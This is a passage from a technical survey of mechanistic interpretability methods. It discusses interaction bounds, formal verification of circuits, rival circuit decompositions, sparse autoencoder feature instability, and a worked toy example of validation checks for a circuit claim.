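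In a residual stream, how loose the bound is also depends on the directions of the changes. Suppose that the later layers curve strongly along only one direction. In a 768-dimensional stream, an unrelated change typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with that direction, so the interaction between two such changes is typically about 768 times smaller than the bound. The changes that matter in a trained network are less random than this, since the later layers have been trained to use them, but the researcher can't know in advance how loose the bound will be.

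The largest curvature is also hard to find. Taking the highest value from sampled points underestimates it, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. The bound is therefore most useful for small changes and for claims about every patch in a small region, since no finite number of forward passes can check all of those patches.

### Ranking certificates

Kendiukhov applied a related idea to rankings of components in the models of gene activity. If each score may be biased, the order of two components is certain only when their scores are far enough apart. On average, Kendiukhov could certify the order of 6.69% of pairs at λ = 1 and 0.32% at λ = 3.

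The supplementary note with these figures calls λ a "structural multiplier" but doesn't say what it multiplies. The natural reading is that it scales the bias allowed in each score. If $b_i$ is the basic allowance for component $i$ and $s_i$ is its score, the order of two components is then certain when

$$s_i-s_j>\lambda\,(b_i+b_j)$$

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 with allowances of 0.15 each would keep their order until λ reached 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, which is a breakdown value for the claim that the first component matters more. On this reading, about one pair in fifteen had a breakdown value above 1, and about one in three hundred had one above 3.

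These certificates are the closest thing to a breakdown analysis found so far in interpretability, though other studies may well contain one. Kendiukhov recommends publishing them with mechanistic claims, along with the ratio of the additivity residual to the total effect. Kendiukhov adds in a LessWrong post, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, that the problem is probably relevant to language models too.

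Most of the 93% of pairs without a certificate at λ = 1 could still be in the right order. A certificate has to hold for the worst case within the allowance, so a correct ranking can go uncertified when the allowance is loose. Set search also has only a small advantage over single-head scores in language models, which suggests that interactions change rankings less than worst-case bounds imply.

### Guarantees over a continuous region

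Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches its network on every input in a region. For an image $x$, the circuit must satisfy

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values, and the tolerance $\delta$ limits how far their outputs may differ. The condition is checked by connecting the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and running a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The algorithm starts from the full network and tries to remove one component at a time, removing it only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

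They compared this with the usual approach of checking the tolerance on sampled inputs. The components were neurons for the digit images and, for the others, convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Average time, proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
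| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second each. The proved circuits were all robust because the algorithm builds them to be, and this guarantee required only 0.7 to 3.3 extra components on average.

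Under a second guarantee, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance when the components outside the circuit are set to any values that some input in the region could produce. Circuits found by replacing those components with zeros or averages met this condition only 33% to 63% of the time. Proving the guarantee took up to 90 minutes per circuit on average, and the proved circuits were about as small as the others. For these networks, a researcher can therefore prove a result for a whole range of ablation values instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

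Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in a circuit. In their toy network, the correct output is $x_2$. One unit carries $x_2$ and two others carry $x_1$, and the network combines the units with exclusive-or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of the three units breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves it correct. They prove that their algorithm leaves no unnecessary components if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds for their two guarantees together. It doesn't hold for ordinary logit-difference scores in GPT-2 small, where the heads outside the indirect-object circuit shift the output towards the wrong name once that circuit is corrupted.

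The radius $\epsilon$ plays a similar role to $\bar M$. Repeating the proof with larger regions until it fails would give a breakdown radius, although a failed proof may only mean that the verifier's bounds were too loose. The guarantee is stronger than a relative-magnitudes bound because it doesn't assume that unseen inputs behave like seen ones, but it covers only inputs inside the region.

Verification also takes a lot of computation. The networks came from standard verification benchmarks and are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Language models raise a further problem because text is discrete. A small region around a sentence's embeddings may contain no other sentence, so a proof covering that region might not apply to any new prompt.

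### Measuring instead of bounding

These bounds are unnecessary when one more forward pass would measure the violation. The separate effects of noising each of the indirect-object circuit's 26 heads add up to 5.66 logits. Suppose a researcher concludes that noising all of them together would lower the logit difference by more than 3. The breakdown value is 2.66 logits, the smallest reduction from interactions between heads that would make the conclusion false. Readers could argue about whether interactions might be that large, but one additional run per prompt pair measures the joint effect. It is 4.75 logits, so the conclusion holds.

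The bound would have been much less informative than this measurement and might have required more work, since someone has to choose and defend an $\bar M$. It could also have given false reassurance, as in the example of head 9.6.

Bounds are worth computing for claims that go beyond the runs a researcher can carry out, such as claims about untested kinds of text or networks that nobody has trained. The argument from random draws works particularly well for retraining, because copies of a network that differ only in their random seeds are draws from one distribution. After measuring an interaction in 19 copies, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the interaction in the next copy will be no larger than the largest of the 19. Training that many copies is affordable for a model the size of GPT-2 small, but few laboratories could do it for a frontier model.

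## Looking for rival decompositions that pass the same tests

More than one decomposition can pass all the checks described so far. In the earlier example of a model with two duplicate circuits, either circuit would be perfectly faithful, beat random circuits and keep its score on new prompts. A researcher who stopped after finding one would have no evidence that the other existed.

To search for rival decompositions, a researcher first fixes the prompts, the intervention, the score and the pass mark. They then enumerate every alternative, or sample them if there are too many, and count how many pass. Finally, they check whether the ones that pass disagree about anything that matters, such as the effect of ablating a particular head, because a large count means little if they don't.

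### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues ran this search on networks small enough to enumerate. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They tested two ways of finding an explanation, one starting from the location of the computation and the other from the algorithm. For the first, they ran every sub-network alone, kept those with perfect accuracy, and looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. For the second, they wrote down a formula and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when values were swapped between runs.

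The search that started with the location found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The search that started with the algorithm covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, including at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

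Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they use different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition counts some near-duplicates as incompatible. For one circuit they list all 24 labellings, but these give the neurons only six distinct sets of values across the four possible inputs. For example, two labellings differ only in whether a neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P", where P means "not both inputs are on" and Q means "neither input is on". P is true whenever Q is, so the two gates always give the same output.

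The remaining six differ in the cut-off they use to separate a neuron's low values from its high ones. One neuron's activation falls as more inputs are on, so it computes "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a high one. Saying that the neuron counts how many inputs are on would be at least as natural, but the method allows only logic gates. This inflates the totals, but the conclusion still holds because the same network has 58 other perfect circuits.

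### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for rival decompositions in pretrained language models, since toy networks might be unusual. Yavuz started from a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed a large model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change.

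A question like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, first to Simba and then to Scar. For each such question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

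Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons each flipped the preference.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the intermediate name by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing one model's results, and the models also differ in confidence.

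Arithmetic could explain much of this pattern. If effects added exactly and none were negative, two separate subsets could each flip the preference only if the whole group's effect were more than twice the lead. This condition is easier to meet when the lead is small, even if the model computes confident and unsure answers in the same way. Patching the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the lead in the typical case. So part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba", and there may be many ways to disrupt an answer.

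A second experiment shows why the criteria have to match the claim. In a smaller model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The results support the claim that the answer depends on these neurons, but not that they are where the model represents Paris.

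### Circuits chosen to avoid each other

When a network is too large for a researcher to list every possible decomposition, they can still search for rivals. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. Each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on all the prompts when the connections outside it were set to zero.

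Twenty such circuits had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 alone gave the right name over 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues banned these three, the search found no circuit above 80% for the whole task, though it did find good circuits for each half when they split the task by the order of the names. They conclude that no small core is indispensable, which is true of each half of the task but not of the task as usually defined.

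The three connections run from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and then to the output. Surprisingly, 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which pushes against the right answer in the intact model. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every position and suppresses whatever names it finds. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, it would suppress "John" more. If so, the three-connection circuit does the task in a way that the full model doesn't rely on. Corrupting head 10.7 in the full model *raises* the logit difference by about 1.25, contrary to the circuit's prediction, so this one additional intervention is enough to reject the circuit as an account of how the full model works.

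A search can also find no rival. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from another prompt and counted the set as sufficient if the answer usually followed the other prompt. They studied GPT-2 small and five models that shared its architecture and differed from each other only in random seed. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. In GPT-2 small, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. With a stricter threshold, some of the five also needed three. A smallest circuit can therefore be unique within one model and still differ between equally accurate models.

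### When two analysts choose different settings

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions of the same system if they used the same tool with different defensible settings. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and crossed seven analysis choices, taking every option from a published implementation.

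Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its pass mark. A fixed program wrote a short description of each circuit, giving the layers it was mainly in and how many components it involved. The descriptions from two randomly chosen combinations differed 73.2% of the time. The most common description (41.1%) was of a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was of a sparse circuit in the late layers.

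Mahale then calculated how often the statements would differ if the analysts agreed on one choice in advance:

| What the analysts agree on | Statements that differ |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The prompt variant | 72.3% |
| The kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| The pass mark | 70.7% |
| The objective of the search | 70.2% |
| The kind of ablation | 70.1% |
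| The score for judging a circuit | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, which is also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Each option is defensible, but they don't all serve the same purpose. One of the four scores measures how much damage removing a circuit does, and another measures how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves by itself. These are different estimands, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit to rank first on both. The sample of prompts is the clearest example of a choice that doesn't change the question, and it makes almost no difference. Much of the 73% therefore comes from analysts answering different questions. This is a reason to state the question, and not necessarily evidence of rival answers to the same one.

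Circuits scored by the damage from removing them are also overrepresented among those that met the pass mark, at 52% instead of the planned 25%. This is because combinations using that score nearly always produced a circuit, while 78% of those that scored preserved behaviour produced none.

A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were right on about half the prompts, which is no better than guessing if the test is a choice between the two names. When only circuits of the same size are compared, about 87% of the remaining disagreements are between ten-connection circuits, which few researchers would publish as explanations.

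The results for medium-sized circuits are harder to dismiss. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the statements differed 43% to 58% of the time for sizes between 100 and 2,000 connections. At 5,000 connections and above they never differed, probably because circuits that large include nearly every component. Averaged over all sizes, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits do carry information. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

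### Noise that looks like rivalry

Two circuits can also differ because the data were too noisy to determine which connections belong. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time. For each pair of circuits, they calculated overlap by dividing the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they used newly generated prompts or paraphrases. Each resample leaves out about a third of the original prompts, which may explain the lower overlap.

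The scores for individual connections are already noisy. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. With effects estimated from gradients, it was often larger than the average. When a search keeps only connections that score above a threshold, small changes in these scores produce different circuits.

Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two circuits for the Greater-Than task had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three. They disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither is clearly better. Two circuits for the indirect-object task shared one connection out of 14, but both disagreed with the model about 69% of the time, which is too often to count them as rival explanations.

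Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish this instability, which more prompts could reduce, from non-identifiability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap over 100 resamples is at least 0.8. A circuit could meet that threshold and still have a rival, because a search method might pick the same one of two duplicate circuits every time.

High overlap can even come from how a program breaks ties. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads from two versions of a model. The sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random.

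### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features, starting with the choice of how many features to learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

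Larger dictionaries can add missing features, but they can also replace basic features with combinations of them. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though the six features are more basic.

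To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. It explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are not just combinations of these simpler ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task. Whether a model "has a feature for Einstein" therefore depends on which dictionary is used.

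### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size also differ from one training run to the next. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in nearly every other run, and about 10% had a match in almost none. Training for longer reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

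Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were often active on a particular word fragment or punctuation mark. These results are reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but not to a researcher whose claim is about an unstable feature.

Many of the unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. Infinitely many pairs of directions span the same plane, so one run may find one pair and the next run another. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs largely occupied the same subspace. They then built artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane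 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Agreement between runs also works as a placebo test. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. But agreement doesn't prove correctness. The most reproducible type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that another type appeared stable because every run started with the same directions.

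Researchers sometimes argue that unstable dictionaries can still support stable conclusions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, retrained the autoencoder and found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different runs. It also measured how localised the causal effects were and found this stable, but across retrainings of the underlying network rather than the autoencoder. A direct test would check whether several dictionaries for one network give the same localisation.

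### Rivals that do the same computation

Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

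Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers that used one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests told the rules apart. The team also found that the usual way of evaluating circuits hides how many different sets of connections can do the same computation. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, not just the ones the search selected. Keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

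Mahale replies that the circuits in the seven-choice study were not interchangeable. They barely agreed on *which* prompts they got right, after allowing for how often each circuit was right (κ = 0.015). But circuits that are little better than guessing will make unrelated errors whatever their mechanism, so this figure is weak evidence about the accurate ones. The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the search method and task fixed, a setting where equivalent circuits are plausible, while Mahale's analysts were partly answering different questions.

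### Stricter criteria

Stricter tests rule out some rival circuits. Chen and colleagues first required only that circuits for the indirect-object task favour the right name, and the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they required the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Some of the variation between circuits therefore arose because the first test ignored most of the output, but circuits that passed the stricter test could still differ substantially.

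Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler, sparser explanations still left more than one candidate in their small networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to include a justification for anything it leaves out. Restricting the form of the map from network to algorithm, for example to linear maps, also removes rivals, but then the answer depends on whether the restriction is right.

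### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. If the goal is to understand how the network works, they think current criteria are too weak and uniqueness may be impossible to achieve.

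Some claims avoid the problem because they are weaker. The claim "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" needs only one example, and finding a second set doesn't contradict it. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A claim that no such set exists is much harder to support, because it requires ruling out every possible set.

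Uniqueness can also matter when the goal is control. A researcher needs only one set of components that produces a behaviour to switch it on, but has to disable every such set to switch it off reliably.

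## One claim carried through all the checks

The checks are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work by hand. The following network is invented. Its input $x$ is 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Component A writes $2x$. Component B reads both the input and A's output $a$, and writes

$$b=\max\big(0,\;0.75\,(2x-a)\big)$$

The network's output is $a+b$. B therefore writes nothing as long as A writes $2x$, and it makes up three quarters of any shortfall.

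Compensation in real models is messier. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model made another layer compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it might have explained the backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

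Suppose a researcher who has noticed A but not B claims that A does the work.

### Fixing the claim before the first run

"A does the work" could mean that restoring A restores the output, or that the network loses the output without A. One number can describe both only if A's denoising and noising effects are about equal. The researcher should decide in advance how far apart these effects can be before the phrase becomes misleading. Suppose the limit is a quarter of the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, which is 0.5 here.

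*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a good reason for setting such limits early. A claim that misses its limit has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. That would be tempting here, because the claim about A is about to fail and a weaker one is available.

### The eight runs

The input, A and B can each take a clean or a corrupted value, which gives eight runs:

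| Run | $x$ | A writes | B writes | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A | 1 | 0 (patched) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Denoise A | 0 | 2 (patched) | 0 | 2 |
| Noise B | 1 | 2 | 0 (patched) | 2 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0 | 0 (patched) | 0 |
| Noise both | 1 | 0 (patched) | 0 (patched) | 0 |
| Denoise both | 0 | 2 (patched) | 0 (patched) | 2 |

Noising A lowers the output by 0.5 and denoising it raises the output by 2, so A's interaction with the rest of the network is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Its magnitude is three times the limit, so the claim fails. Noising B alone doesn't change the output, while noising A and B together lowers it by 2, so the pair's cross-interaction is 2 − 0.5 − 0 = +1.5.

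The interaction is negative and the cross-interaction is positive, as usual with redundant components, because A matters less when B can replace its output than when B is gone. Both have size 1.5 because both come from the "noise A" run, the only run in which B writes anything.

A small change to the network shows why the researcher needs both numbers. Without the "max", B could also write negative values. Denoising A would then make B write −1.5, so the output would rise by only 0.5, the same as the noising effect. A's interaction would be zero and the claim would meet the limit. But noising both components would still lower the output by 2, and the cross-interaction would still be +1.5, so only the joint run reveals B in both versions of the network.

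### What each score shows

| Score | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attribution on the clean run | 2 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 2 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noising effect when the other component is already noised | 2 | 1.5 |

Direct attribution and denoising agree perfectly, which might look like confirmation. Faithfulness might seem to add support, because A alone keeps the whole output of 2 when the researcher noises everything else. Attribution patching may also hide the disagreement with noising. The clean run sits exactly at the corner of the "max", where software commonly takes the slope to be 0. The gradient then leaves out B, so attribution patching predicts a noising effect of 2 instead of 0.5.

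B's own scores are all zero, including the score for its interaction with the rest of the network. Gong and colleagues prove their result about dormant backups using a similar toy network, in which the backup completely replaces the lost output.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reveal the omission. The test compares how the circuit and the full network respond to losing the same part. The full network loses 0.5 when A is removed, whereas a circuit made of A alone loses 2, a mismatch of 1.5. Adding B to the circuit reduces the mismatch to zero. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured a mismatch of 0.47 for a circuit without the backup heads. The mismatch fell to 0.24 when they added the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, and was 0.50 when they added random heads. But adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to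 0.18, even though removing those heads matched removing the documented backups less closely. A small mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones.

### Two placebos that pass

Suppose the network also has a second, unrelated output, and a component D that writes $2x$ to that output only. Noising A should not change the second output. Noising D changes D's activation as much as noising A changes A's, but it should not change the first output. Both placebo tests pass, so the researcher has some evidence that patches of this size don't cause general damage.

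Neither placebo provides any information about B, because both results would be the same in a network without B. A researcher who picked a "component that should not matter" by looking for one with no noising effect might even pick B. Repeating the placebo with A already noised avoids this mistake, since noising D then still has no effect, while noising B causes a drop of 1.5.

In a language model, the researcher also has to choose where the patched values come from. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies head activations from a donor prompt and compares the effect with two placebos. One uses a donor with the same rule and number of examples but different random tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. Those random heads could easily include a dormant backup, because a dormant backup has no effect when patched alone.

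A placebo can also be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether language models use a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint had changed. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the hint had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The scrambled-label direction is the better placebo because it went through every step of the real analysis except the one that supplies the information being tested.

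Eftekharizadeh concludes from such a failure only that the claim is "not established", since the model might use the hint by a route the experiment didn't touch. The same paper recommends recording how far each intervention actually moves the activations, because directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. In the invented network, A and D both move by exactly 2.

### Separate prompts for the search and the estimate

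The invented network has only two possible inputs, so no sampling is needed. Suppose instead that it reads $x$ from sentences, and that A's interaction has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompt pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.1 and the 95% confidence interval would be about −1.7 to −1.3.

The researcher could treat the two effects as equivalent only if this whole interval lay between −0.5 and 0.5, according to the rule in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists. The interval lies entirely outside that range, so additivity fails by more than the limit. If the interval had crossed the limit, the researcher would have needed to run more prompts.

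If this check determines what gets reported, the final estimate should come from different prompts, because noise that lowers the measured denoising effect also brings the interaction closer to zero.

Eftekharizadeh divides the data into three parts: one for building a method, one for fixing remaining choices such as the layer, and one to analyse only once. A fixed rule assigns each question to a part based on the question's identity, so the same question can't end up in two parts. For the claim about A, the researcher could look for important components and their backups on one set of prompts, check the interaction on another, and estimate the effects on a third.

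When a check finds no effect, a paper should report the smallest effect the check could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues do this for their finding that circuits for rare and common tokens work equally well on each other's prompts. The smallest difference in accuracy their test could detect with 80% power was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

### A ranking on untested prompts

Adding a component C that writes $0.8x$ to the first output raises the clean output to 2.8. The effects of A and B don't change, because the network adds C's output to theirs. C's noising and denoising effects are both 0.8.

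A's denoising effect is larger than C's by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose that this gap has moved by at most 0.6 between the families of prompts that the researcher has tested. If it moves by at most $\bar M$ times as much on an untested family, the gap there lies within

$$1.2\pm0.6\,\bar M$$

At $\bar M=1$ this is 0.6 to 1.8, and at $\bar M=2$ it is 0 to 2.4. A therefore stays ahead of C for any $\bar M$ below 2, the breakdown value.

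The ranking holds only for denoising. Noising C reduces performance by 0.8 and noising A reduces it by 0.5, so C is more important if importance is judged by how much losing a component hurts the network. This is true for any value of $\bar M$, because noising and denoising effects are different quantities.

Whether 2 is reassuring depends on which prompt families were used to measure the 0.6. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the indirect-object task and found that the circuits form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 they depended heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes of wording. If every tested family put the names in the same order, changing that order could move the gap by much more than 0.6.

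With real data, the interval also has to allow for sampling error in 1.2 and 0.6, which usually lowers the breakdown value. *HonestDiD*, the software for Rambachan and Roth's method, does this automatically and prints an interval for each value of $\bar M$. Its demonstration estimates how much Medicaid expansion raised insurance coverage in 2014. The interval is 0.9 to 8.0 percentage points at $\bar M=1.5$ and −0.1 to 8.8 at $\bar M=2$, so the breakdown value is just under 2. The whole series is more useful than the breakdown value alone because readers can see how large the effect might be at the $\bar M$ they find plausible.

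### The order of the checks and what they cost

The table counts new forward passes for each prompt pair. The researcher can reuse any run from an earlier check on the same pair.

| Check | New passes per pair | What to do if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the claim, the output measure and the limit | 0 | Reword the claim until some result could contradict it |
| 2. Run clean, corrupted, noised and denoised versions for A | 4 | Report both effects and stop describing either as A's share |
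| 3. Run placebos | 0 for a second output, 2 for each matched component (with A intact and with A noised) | Call the claim "not established" and fix the intervention before going on |
| 4. Noise every other component, with A intact and with A noised | 2 for each component | Add the backup to the claim and repeat checks 2 and 3 for the set |
| 5. Repeat the main runs for A and B on new prompts | 6 | Report the new figures and look for differences between the two sets of prompts |
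| 6. Denoise A and C in other prompt families | 4 in each family | Limit the ranking to the tested families, or test the family that matters |
| 7. Search for rivals | About as many as the original search | Report the rival and find an intervention on which the two accounts disagree |

Placebos come early because a failed one casts doubt on every later patching result. The fourth check takes by far the most compute because, for one head of GPT-2 small, it has to test the 143 others. The second and fourth checks together take 290 passes per pair, or 13,920 for 48 pairs, while the fifth takes only 600 for 100 pairs. It therefore makes sense to search for backups on a few prompts and confirm them on many. Even the search is fast, and Gong and colleagues report that scoring all the heads on 48 prompts with one GPU took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

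Like any test of pairs, the fourth check can miss backups that compensate for each other. To look for missed backups, the researcher can noise A together with all the backups found so far and check what output remains. In the invented network, noising A and B leaves an output of 0.8, which is exactly what C writes, so there is no sign of another route. In a real network, however, effects could cancel and hide one.

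The researcher can search for rivals by removing the claimed circuit and running the original search again on what is left. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The new searches found circuits with faithfulness near zero. According to the paper, a backup might still appear with a different search objective, different prompts or a much larger set of connections. In the two-component version of the invented network, the same procedure finds B, which alone keeps 1.5 of the output of 2. With a faithfulness of 75%, B would count as a rival if the pass mark were 70% but not if it were 80%, so the researcher should publish the score itself.

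### A paragraph for the paper

Lin and Liu ask authors to state their assumptions and what happens if they fail. For the invented network with all its components, and with the effects estimated on 100 new prompt pairs, a paper could print:

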